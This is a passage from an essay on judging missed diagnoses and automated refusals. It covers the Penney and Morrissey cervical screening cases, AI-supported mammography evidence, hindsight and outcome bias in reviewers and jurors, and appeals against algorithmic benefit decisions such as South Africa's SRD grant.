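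The phrase "absolute confidence" came from an exchange with one of the authority's own experts, Dr Hudson. The judge asked her whether a screener should pass on for further review anything they weren't absolutely confident was normal, and she said yes. That answer was hard to reconcile with her view that the screener could still reasonably have cleared Mrs Penney's slide.

The authority also argued that some false negatives were unavoidable, since national standards from 1996 expected screeners to detect 85% to 95% of abnormal smears. The judges accepted this, and they stressed that a woman can't prove negligence just by showing that she developed cancer after a negative result. But they saw no conflict between a 5% to 15% miss rate and a finding that these particular slides had obvious abnormalities. The accepted rate allows for competent screeners missing a few scattered or subtle cells,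 but that doesn't mean every miss is of this kind.

*Health authority loses cervical smear appeal* (Dyer, 1999) reports that the Department of Health supported the appeal because it feared courts would demand unattainable accuracy. The authority warned that screeners would swamp the system with doubtful slides. The court wasn't persuaded, because an unnecessary referral usually meant some anxiety and a repeat smear, while a missed cancer could kill.

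The judge gave little weight to the laboratory's overall record. An official inquiry had found poor management and repeated misreporting there, but he used its report only as background. He said he would have given the same limited weight to evidence that the laboratory was well run. Under this approach, a hospital that defends a single decision by citing its AI system's overall accuracy could expect similar treatment.

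The court also limited its use of hindsight. A later cancer can be evidence of what was on a slide without being evidence that the screener should have recognised it. The judge had to ignore the women's cancers when deciding how much care the screeners owed. But when the experts disagreed about what one of Mrs Palmer's slides showed, the court thought her later cancer could support those who saw serious abnormalities.

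The slides had been re-read, but not under well-controlled conditions. A Birmingham laboratory had checked Mrs Cannon's slide in 1996 and again called it negative, but the judge had no details and suspected that the check had been quick. One of the claimants' experts had asked screeners in his own laboratory to examine the slides, but the judge thought this exercise had only "fringe relevance" because it was flawed. A properly blinded re-reading would have been useful evidence on the second question.

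### Ruth Morrissey's two slides

Ruth Morrissey had two clear smear results, in 2009 and 2012, from CervicalCheck, Ireland's national cervical screening programme. Doctors found she had cervical cancer in 2014. She was terminally ill by the time she and her husband sued Quest and Medlab, the two laboratories that had read the slides, and the Health Service Executive (HSE), which ran the programme.

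Irish courts use principles from a case called *Dunne*, which resemble *Bolam* and *Bolitho*. A professional is negligent only if nobody of equal standing and skill, acting with ordinary care, would have made the same failure. Following common practice is no defence if the practice has defects that ought to be obvious. In 2019 the High Court combined this standard with the three questions from *Penney*, and Reilly (2020), in *In pursuit of absolute confidence*, describes what it found:

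| Slide | Abnormal cells | Was the screener negligent in not identifying them? | Other finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Quest | Visible | Yes, a competent screener should have seen them | None |
| 2012, Medlab | Visible, but hard to tell from normal cells | No, a careful screener could have missed them | Medlab negligently failed to check that the sample was adequate |

The court awarded the couple about €2.1 million. Medical bodies warned that every error would now count as negligence and that screening might become unworkable.

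The Supreme Court rejected that reading in March 2020. Chief Justice Frank Clarke said that a screener should give a clear result only if they have no doubt that the sample is adequate and contains nothing suspicious. According to The Irish Times' *Court rejects fears it has created new health screening standard*, he stressed that this rule came from the profession, because all the relevant expert witnesses had agreed on it. He also thought the phrase "absolute confidence" might have caused more confusion than clarity.

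The court pointed to the 2012 slide to answer the fear that every miss would be negligent. The Irish Times' *‘Doomsday predictions’ over court approach to cervical case dismissed* reports that Clarke accepted that competent screeners can disagree about whether there is any doubt at all about a slide. For this reason, the High Court had found that Medlab was not negligent in failing to spot the cells on that slide, even though they were there. Clarke added that screeners in the United Kingdom already worked to the same standard and their programmes had not collapsed.

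The limits of screening can excuse a screener for missing something faint, but not for clearing a slide that a competent screener would have found doubtful, since passing it on for further review takes little effort.

Some clinicians remained uneasy. Cliona Murphy, who chaired Ireland's Institute of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, told Reilly that talk of an "all-clear" feeds a myth of medical certainty. Marie Culliton, speaking for a professional body of laboratory scientists, said having no doubt isn't normally the same as having absolute confidence. Her objection to the wording is fair, but the court had settled on "no doubt", which she said was already standard practice.

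Murphy also mentioned countries such as Sweden and New Zealand, which compensate patients without proof of fault. Under the Irish approach, one woman can receive compensation while another who is just as ill gets none. If Morrissey's only slide had been the one from 2012, and Medlab had checked the sample properly, she would have had no claim over the missed cells.

### The independent review of CervicalCheck

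After the CervicalCheck scandal broke in 2018, the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists in London led a review of 1,659 slides from 1,038 women, of whom 1,034 had developed cancer. The panel told Ireland's parliament that screeners from a Scottish hospital and consultants from the English programme had re-read the slides (Oireachtas, 2019).

The panel's result differed from the original for 308 women, the Medical Independent reported. For 159 of them, CervicalCheck had missed a chance to prevent the cancer or find it earlier, and 12 of these women had died, according to The Irish Times' *CervicalCheck review*.

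The panel confirmed 55.1% of the slides that CervicalCheck had originally called negative. It read almost 15% as showing low-grade changes and 30% as showing high-grade changes. The review covered almost only women who later had cancer and left out the far larger number who had a negative smear and stayed healthy, so it doesn't show that nearly half of all CervicalCheck's negative results were wrong. It also had the same weakness as an unmixed mammogram review, because anyone who knew its purpose knew that nearly every slide came from a woman with cancer.

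A better comparison is a similar audit in England, which confirmed 51% of negative slides, according to an official answer in the Oireachtas (2019). The two programmes look about equally good at reading slides, which fits the minister's conclusion, in the Department of Health's *Minister for Health publishes Report of the Independent Expert Panel Review*, that CervicalCheck was working effectively. But this comparison can't show whether any one of the 159 women was the victim of negligence, because that requires asking the three *Penney* questions about her slide.

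### The results that women didn't get

CervicalCheck had already been auditing the earlier smears of women who developed cancer. According to The Journal, nobody told at least 221 women that their audits suggested a different response to their smear would have been right. Morrissey's audit results had reached the programme by 2015. She learned of them in mid-2018, after making her own inquiries, according to Hayes Solicitors' *‘Dunne’ principles remain the appropriate legal test for medical negligence in Ireland*.

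The High Court treated this silence as a separate wrong and awarded a nominal €10,000 against the HSE. That was far less than the award for the misread slides, perhaps because telling her in 2015 couldn't have undone the missed diagnosis. But a woman has an interest in knowing what happened to her even if the screener did nothing wrong, and she can't judge whether to bring a claim without seeing the audit.

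Before sending individual reports, the review panel showed a draft letter to a group of affected women and one bereaved relative, who asked for changes and wanted every woman to be able to receive her report at an appointment with a health professional. If a programme tells a woman that experts now see abnormal cells on her old slide, it should also explain that they were looking at it with hindsight.

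### AI in the Swedish trial

AI now helps radiologists read mammograms, and the best evidence on this comes from a Swedish randomised trial called MASAI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the trial, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had the usual reading by two radiologists (*Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, The ASCO Post). The AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers.

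| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first two rows are from Diagnostic Imaging (2026) and the third is from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI (about 82 women, compared with about 93 without it), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. The trial's main aim was to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse than the usual reading, and it succeeded.

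The detection rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, a difference of about 80, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still help, but the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% doesn't mean that AI prevented 80 women from having an interval cancer.

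To review the case of any one of the 82 women in the AI group, a reviewer would need to know how the AI affected the reading of her images. The AI may have given her a low score, so only one radiologist read them. It may have marked the tumour, but the radiologist dismissed the mark. Or it may have marked a harmless spot and drawn attention away from the tumour. The programme should therefore keep the score, the marks and the radiologists' notes.

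### Re-reading a cancer that AI missed

When a woman is later diagnosed with cancer, a reviewer can rerun the same version of the AI reader on her old mammogram without hindsight affecting the result. This is impossible with a radiologist who has seen the diagnosis. But the rerun will normally produce the same score, which confirms what the AI did without showing whether the miss was excusable. A newer version might find the cancer, but it wasn't available at the time, and the developer may have trained it on that mammogram.

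The reviewer also needs to know which cut-off the AI was using when it read the mammogram. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms, and the system flagged 25% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings. When the researchers then ran it in 12 working clinics, without letting it affect care, they found that its cut-off needed adjusting because the new mammograms differed from the old ones.

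How many interval cancers an AI "finds" in old mammograms depends heavily on that cut-off. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes how two radiologists reviewed Swedish interval cancers, viewing each screening mammogram before they saw the one taken at diagnosis. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that the AI gave its highest score to 143 of 429 cancers. In 83 of those (19% of all 429), it had marked the right place and the radiologists could see the cancer in retrospect. That share fell to 11% if the AI could recall only 4% of women, and to 5% if it could recall only 1%.

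A high score counts as a detection only if the AI also marks the right place. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers and classified eight as missed. The AI marked the right place in 16 of the 46 and only the wrong place in 11. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* studied women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI gave an intermediate or high score to 10 of 18 interval cancers but located only three.

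These studies mostly test whether AI could have caught cancers that people missed. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, for example, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists and AI assess 119 Swiss interval cancers, and the radiologists saw possible signs in 37. The opposite case, where AI misses a cancer that people would have seen, matters more if AI replaces a human reader.

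*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* provides an estimate from Norway. If a programme let the AI clear the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores, it would clear 1.8% of the women whose cancers radiologists had found at screening. At the Norwegian programme's earlier detection rate of about 56 cancers per 10,000 screens, that is about 10 women in every 100,000. The Swedish trial doesn't show that this would be safe, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

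If one of those 10 women complained, the programme could have radiologists read her mammogram blind. If nine in ten saw the cancer, the programme couldn't blame the limits of mammography. It might still argue that the AI finds more cancers overall, but in *Penney* an accepted miss rate didn't excuse the failure to act on plainly visible abnormalities. The miss could also reveal a fault in the system, so the reviewer should check whether the AI gives low scores to other cancers that look similar.

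The "no doubt" rule is harder to apply to an AI score, which always leaves some doubt. Someone at the programme decides how much doubt to accept by setting the cut-off. A court would probably examine that choice and, following *Bolitho*, might ask whether the programme weighed the risks and benefits defensibly. The rule also came from evidence about smears, where a second look takes little effort. In mammography, radiologists don't recall every woman with a subtle change, which is why the category of minimal signs exists.

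In *Morrissey*, the Supreme Court also held that the HSE had a duty to the women that it couldn't pass on to the laboratories, so it was liable for the laboratories' negligence. A programme that buys AI readings might likewise remain liable to a woman whose cancer was missed, even if it could recover the money from the supplier. Because an AI system can't itself be negligent in law, her lawyers would have to show that the people who built, chose or monitored it were careless, or that the product was defective.

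AI also makes it easy to re-read everyone's old mammograms, which raises a new version of CervicalCheck's disclosure problem. In the Norwegian study, 38% of interval cancers had been among the 10% of examinations with the highest AI scores. At a rate of about 18 interval cancers per 10,000 screens, a programme that re-read the mammograms of 100,000 screened women would find some 9,500 with high scores and no cancer found at screening. Only about 70 of them, or one in 140, would go on to have an interval cancer. Writing to all 9,500 would frighten many healthy women, so the programme might reasonably offer extra tests only to those with the very highest scores. But if a woman has already been diagnosed with cancer and the programme has re-read her mammogram, it should tell her what it found.

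## How outcomes and error rates sway the people who judge

People who review a missed cancer or a refused claim usually know how it turned out, and this can distort the review in two ways. Hindsight bias makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was. Once the late notice from Ana's employer is on file, a reviewer may feel that anybody could have guessed her job was over. Outcome bias affects the verdict directly. A reviewer may know that only 2% of payroll refusals are wrong and still think worse of this refusal because it was wrong.

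### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) reports three experiments on hindsight bias. A wiki entry, *Hindsight bias*, describes the best-known set-up, in which five groups of students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. Four groups each heard a different ending, and the fifth heard none. All five then estimated how likely each ending had been, based only on the account. People tended to give a higher probability to the ending they had heard, whether or not it was true. They were largely unaware of this, and overestimated what they would have known without being told.

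Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. In *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant effect, with a difference of only 0.12 standard deviations across all their comparisons. By contrast, Roese and Vohs (2012), in a paper also titled *Hindsight Bias*, reviewed a literature of more than 800 papers that had found the bias in fields as different as medical diagnosis and labour disputes. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to depend a lot on the task.

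The evidence for outcome bias is more consistent. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died.

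Baron and Hershey also had 40 people rate decisions about gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. When a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, his decision got an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, his decision got 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A fair roulette wheel decided the gambles, so no one could have predicted the result.

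Outcomes can still be fair evidence when the decision-maker knew things that the reviewer doesn't. A bad result then suggests that the risk may have looked high beforehand. This argument is weaker for an AI system with complete records. If Ana's agency kept the file, the instructions and the output, the reviewer can see what information the model had. Learning that Ana was entitled after all then gives the reviewer no further evidence about whether the refusal was reasonable.

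In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked had said that outcomes shouldn't count, but only 44 people in the replication agreed. Even those 44 gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death. So most people see nothing wrong with judging a decision by its result, and those who object can't be relied on to avoid it.

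### Doctors reviewing identical care

Professional reviewers have the same problem. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

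In a more recent Dutch experiment, reported in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors graded trainee doctors in six written cases. Each trainee made an error, and the final paragraph of the case described either a good or a bad outcome. In one case, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung, and the patient either recovered or turned out to have the clot. The average grade was above the pass mark of 6 when the outcome was good (6.26) and below it when the outcome was bad (5.25).

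About 97% of the supervisors' comments were about the trainee's reasoning, and hardly any mentioned the outcome. Someone reading these reviews would have had little reason to suspect that the outcome had affected the grade. An agency therefore can't rule out outcome bias just because its reviewers cite only process.

Knowing the outcome doesn't always change how people judge a decision. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024) found large differences in three of four cases, but no significant difference in the fourth, a headache case. The bad outcome in that case was rare, and doctors recognised this whichever ending they read. Knowing the outcome may therefore distort judgment most when the quality of a decision is debatable, which is also when people are likely to ask for a review.

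### When AI flagged what the radiologist missed

With AI, jurors may also learn what the machine thought. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues studied the effect of this in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. They asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. According to Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)*, participants answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" The table shows how many said no, using the figures in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

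| What participants read about AI | Against the radiologist, brain bleed | Against the radiologist, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A flag from the AI raised the share of participants who sided against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. Disclosing the error rates lowered that share by 16 and 24 points for the bleed, but by only six or seven for the cancer. With about 136 people in each condition, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

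Bernstein thinks disclosing an AI's error rate corrects a mistaken belief. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, he suggests that people often think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". A juror who believes this will think it reckless to ignore a flag. Learning that half the flags are false alarms makes disagreeing with the AI seem less strange, and to that extent the juror is better informed.

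But the same figure means that half the flagged scans do show a bleed. If 5% of all scans show a bleed, a flagged scan is ten times as likely to show one as an average scan. The radiologist therefore has good reason to look very carefully, but a juror can't use the figure to determine whether they did.

The 1% figure is even less helpful because it depends on how common the abnormality is. It is a false omission rate, the share of cleared scans that are abnormal. If 1% of a hospital's scans show a bleed, a program that cleared every scan without looking would also have a false omission rate of 1%. Jurors may have taken the low figure to mean that the AI was good, so a bleed it missed must have been hard to see. To judge that, they would have needed to know what share of similar bleeds the AI finds, or how many radiologists see this one when they read the scan blind.

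The researchers suggest that "priming people with the notion of [stochastic] imperfection" in AI may make jurors more lenient towards the radiologist. This sounds more like general leniency than a better assessment of one reading. The experiment can't show which it is, because the case jurors judged had no correct verdict. A future experiment could describe one bleed that nine in ten radiologists would spot and another that only one in ten would. If disclosing the AI's error rate reduced blame equally for both, it would be leading jurors to excuse careless reading.

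Courts should still hear the error rates, since jurors who don't will probably assume they are lower than they are. Courts also need to consider what the rates don't show, which in *Penney* was whether the particular abnormalities were obvious. Similarly, Ana's agency might win sympathy at a hearing by citing its 0.8% error rate, even if its software had dropped a notice in her favour.

### Reading the scan twice

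In a follow-up in March 2026, the same group asked 282 people about a radiologist who missed the brain bleed that AI had flagged. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found against the radiologist who read the scan once, after seeing the flag. Only 53% did so when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag.

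This difference is easier to defend than the effect of the error rates, because a second reading adds care in the case at hand. It also takes time, which Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that practices have to weigh against the lower legal risk. He adds that AI errors can lead radiologists to make mistakes they would not have made alone. A first reading without AI might protect against that, but a hospital could also adopt the routine mainly to look good in court.

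### Harsher on the machine or on the person?

People's reactions to machine errors differ depending on whether researchers measure trust or blame. In a 2015 study of trust, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion". They found that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it beat a human. In 2020, Awad and colleagues asked about blame for imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one, but when both did, people blamed the machine less than the human.

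A third type of study asks how people judge a professional who follows or overrules a machine. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated an American experiment from 2020, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. A cancer patient comes to harm after a doctor gives her either the standard dose of a drug or a nonstandard one. The hospital's AI had recommended either that dose or the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision:

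| Dose given, and what the AI recommended | 1,202 US adults | 248 German doctors | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI recommended | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI recommended | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The US adults rated doctors about 0.4 points higher when the AI supported the dose they gave, whether it was standard or nonstandard. German doctors gave the AI's support the most weight when the dose was nonstandard, but in those cases it made almost no difference to other Germans. None of the groups rated doctors higher for overruling the AI.

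Together with Bernstein's results, this suggests that someone who wrongly disagrees with an AI takes the greater risk. Baird has warned that radiologists may order unnecessary tests to avoid that risk. Staff who check refusals at Ana's agency could face a similar incentive to click "confirm", which would make their checks less useful to claimants.

### What mock cases can't show about real courts

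Researchers use invented cases partly because most malpractice claims settle out of court. Participants read a short description and answer without seeing the scan, hearing experts disagree or discussing the case with other jurors.

Discussion among jurors could shrink or magnify these effects. Suppose 12 jurors each form a first opinion independently, with the probabilities from the 2026 study. Before any discussion, about 95% of juries would have a majority against the radiologist who read the scan once, compared with 47% against the one who read it twice. The 22-point gap among individual jurors would become a 48-point gap among juries.

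These studies also assume that harm has already happened. Tacconelli and colleagues point out that a doctor's overall legal risk depends partly on how likely harm is. If following the AI prevents many injuries, doing so may protect doctors even in a country where juries ignore the AI's advice.

In a recent real case, a jury sided with a doctor despite the patient's severe impairments. Jon Hill, aged 44, had gone to an Idaho emergency room with dizziness and balance problems. The doctor diagnosed vertigo and sent him home, and the next morning someone found him unresponsive after a stroke. But at trial the defence had called an expert who testified only about hindsight bias, not Hill's treatment. In *Hill v. Emergency Medicine of Idaho* (2025), the Idaho Supreme Court ruled this testimony irrelevant and ordered a new trial.

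The court considered the subject within jurors' common understanding, according to Bloomberg Law's *Stroke Patient Gets New Trial in Lawsuit Over Missed Diagnosis* (2025). Lawyers can still raise hindsight in their closing arguments, as Stetson University's *Im not a doctor but Im here to help* (2025) points out. The ruling may do defendants little harm, because outcomes sway even people who already know that outcomes shouldn't count.

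### Safeguards for reviewers

The most direct safeguard is to hide the outcome from whoever judges the decision. A commentary from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, recommends this for classifying diagnostic mistakes, along with an independent panel that follows a structured method. The experiments above support this, since changing the outcome changed the ratings, but few of them included reviewers who saw no outcome.

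Ana's agency would need two reviewers. The first would get her file as it stood on the day of the refusal, without the late notice, and record whether the refusal was reasonable. The second would see everything and decide whether the outcome was wrong and what the agency owes her. Someone other than the first reviewer has to prepare the first reviewer's file, because a reviewer can't forget the notice after reading it.

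Removing the notice isn't enough if the first reviewer knows that the file comes from a complaint. The agency can also mix the file with ordinary refusals and grants, ideally as part of the reviewer's normal work. Radiologists have tested this. In Stockholm, they judged about half as many cancers to have been missed when the scans were mixed with normal ones. Benefit files might give similar results, though they are harder to disguise if staff remember the claimants.

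A third safeguard is to set the standard before anyone opens Ana's file. The agency could write down what a careful official does when a claimant's statement conflicts with a payroll record. Others could then at least see if a reviewer later demanded more than that. It is less clear whether this reduces hindsight bias. Scientists do something similar when they register their predictions before a study, and Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, quotes Blank and colleagues (2026), who observe that people have taken for granted that preregistration protects against hindsight bias.

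The tested remedies are weaker for reviewers who can't avoid knowing the outcome. Aiyer and colleagues cite work from 2016 that reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to a decision-maker's intentions before the evaluation. For an AI decision, the closest equivalent is to read the instructions and the original evidence before anything that came later. In 1977, Slovic and Fischhoff asked people who knew the result of an experiment to explain how it could have come out the other way, which reduced hindsight bias but didn't remove it. Asking reviewers to reflect on their own comments seems to do less. When the Dutch supervisors graded each trainee again after writing feedback, the scores didn't change significantly.

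## Appeals: putting one person's decision right

Ana appeals because she wants the benefit, so whoever hears her appeal needs to see the late notice and any other evidence of her income. Hiding the notice from a reviewer makes sense when the question is instead whether the agency acted reasonably.

### Ana's appeal, from letter to payment

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court set out what a state must offer people before it stops their welfare payments. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) summarises the requirements. Recipients must get timely notice with detailed reasons, and they must be able to question hostile witnesses, present their own evidence in person, and bring a lawyer if they hire one. The decision-maker must be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and explain the decision. US constitutional law protects people applying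 for a benefit, as Ana is, less clearly than people losing one, but the list is still a good guide to what her appeal needs.

The reasons matter most at the start, because she needs them to know what to prove. If the refusal letter gives only "income above the limit", she may send bank statements that don't help. If it cites a payroll entry from the hotel, she knows to ask the hotel for proof of her last day. If it gives only a score of 12%, she has no specific claim to dispute.

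A careful reviewer who saw only the original file would probably refuse her again. The reviewer can find that the outcome was wrong only if she is allowed to submit the hotel's notice as proof.

The reviewer might decide the claim afresh or check only whether the agency had adequate grounds. The US disability system in the 1970s used both methods. Claimants got a fresh decision at each stage within the administration, but a federal court had to accept the administration's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supported them. If the reviewer checks only the agency's grounds, Ana could lose even if she is entitled to the benefit. Rerunning the model on her original file would not be a fresh decision.

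If Ana wins, the agency should pay her from the date she became entitled. It should also correct the payroll entry, or the next automated check may stop her payments. She would often need a separate claim for losses such as bank charges.

Winning her appeal normally changes only her own case. If the appeal uncovers a system fault, someone has to tell the people who maintain the software, and the agency should reopen the other affected claims without waiting for appeals. The programming course with the AI examiner similarly corrected every affected student's result.

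### A million appeals a month

Appeals over South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant repeat the original check. The grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to working-age adults with almost no income. Software checks applicants against government databases and their bank accounts. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any bank deposit could count as income, including a loan or money the applicant received for someone else.

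From August 2021, people who appealed couldn't submit new evidence, so someone whose sister had lent her money for a funeral had no way to explain the deposit. At a later hearing, the government's lawyer argued that applicants learn why they were refused and can update the relevant database. That helps if a record is out of date, but this deposit was real, so there was nothing in the bank's records to correct.

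In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court found several rules of the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant unconstitutional. Judge Twala noted that the government had conceded that the appeal process allowed no further evidence, and he called for a wider process with a complete rehearing. According to Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), the court required appeals to admit new information.

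The government took the case to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard it on 25 August 2026. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the applicants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, said there are a million appeals a month and 99% fail. Brickhill also cited sources that put wrongful exclusions as high as 33%. If a third of the appeals deserved to succeed, about 330,000 people should win each month, but only about 10,000 do. The low success rate can't show that the original decisions were sound, because the appeals relied on the same data.

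The government's best argument, which its lawyer made in court, is that staff could never replace an online system that reaches 15 million people a month. But staff would need to handle only the appeals. If an official could decide 20 a day, a million appeals a month would take about 2,500 officials, which is expensive but possible. A better income check at the first stage would also reduce the number of appeals.

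Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not given judgment by 25 November 2026. About eight million people were receiving the grant, and the government was delaying a permanent income support policy until the ruling.

### Houston's unverifiable teacher scores

An appeal can also fail when the rules allow evidence but nobody can check the calculation. Houston's school district rated teachers partly with software from the company SAS, which used test results to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress. A teacher could lose their job because of a low score. The formula and code were trade secrets, and the district didn't verify the scores itself.

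In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the software than an ordinary teacher. Correcting one teacher's data would also have required rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which might have changed other teachers' scores. So a teacher who suspected a mistake had no practical way to prove it or get it corrected.

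The federal judge, Stephen Smith, allowed the teachers' claim about unfair procedure to go to trial. He rejected their claim that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use, because the Constitution allows governments to use fairly imprecise methods. A scoring system can therefore be good enough to adopt as a policy while its procedures are too weak to support dismissing a particular teacher. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers couldn't verify.

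### Does the model's accuracy count against Ana?

At Ana's hearing, the agency might point out that only 2% of its payroll refusals are wrong. It could argue that the tribunal should start from that figure and demand strong proof from her.

Bayes' rule seems to support the agency. Suppose a notice like the hotel's is 200 times as likely to turn up if the job really ended. Starting from 2%, the odds that the refusal was wrong become

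(0.02 / 0.98) × 200 ≈ 4.1,

or a probability of about 80%. If the tribunal had started from even odds, the notice would have raised the probability to 99.5%. So the model's accuracy appears to weaken her case.

One problem with the calculation is that the 2% error rate covers all payroll refusals, not just those that were appealed. People who know the agency got their income wrong are more likely to appeal than people who know it was right, so the error rate among appeals is probably higher.

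There is also a risk of counting the same evidence twice. The model refused Ana because of the payroll record. If the tribunal weighs that record and then gives the refusal extra weight because the model is usually right, it uses the record against her a second time. If x is everything in the original file and f(x) is the score that the model calculated from it, then for someone who has taken full account of x,

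P(entitled | x, f(x)) = P(entitled | x).

The score adds no evidence to the file because the model had no other information. Once the hotel's notice explains why the record was out of date, the record no longer supports the refusal that relied on it.

The agency could answer that people never take full account of a file, and sometimes that is a good answer. For example, a model may detect a pattern in a scan that a tired radiologist misses, so its score can help even someone reading the same scan. But Ana's case depends on whether she had a job on a certain date. A tribunal that doubts the notice can phone the hotel, which is a much better check than relying on the model's general accuracy.

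Predictions are harder to review. If a patient and an insurer disagree about how many days of rehabilitation she will need, no existing record can settle it. The recovery times of thousands of similar patients are evidence, and her doctor may be too optimistic or too cautious. A reviewer should consider both the statistics and an examination of the patient, and ask whether anything about her makes the comparison misleading.

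### *Mathews v. Eldridge* and the average case

The law also uses averages to decide how much of a hearing someone gets. In 1972 the US government stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing medical reports. He argued that he should have had a hearing before the payments stopped. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court weighed three factors:

- what the person stands to lose
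- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard

The court decided that a hearing after the payments stopped was enough. Disability decisions relied mainly on written medical reports, recipients could respond in writing beforehand, and anyone who later won would receive the payments they had missed. The court said the risk of error should be judged by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

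Suppose a hearing before each refusal would cost Ana's agency $150 and catch half of the wrong refusals, each of which does $3,000 of harm. Across all refusals, 8% are wrong, so a hearing prevents an average of 0.08 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $120 of harm, which is less than it costs. Among hotel workers, 30% of refusals are wrong, so a hearing prevents an average of $450 of harm and is worth holding. The Supreme Court didn't reduce its test to this calculation, but anyone who applies the test still has to choose which group's error rate to use. An agency that quotes its overall error rate of 0.8% will make hearings look even less valuable.

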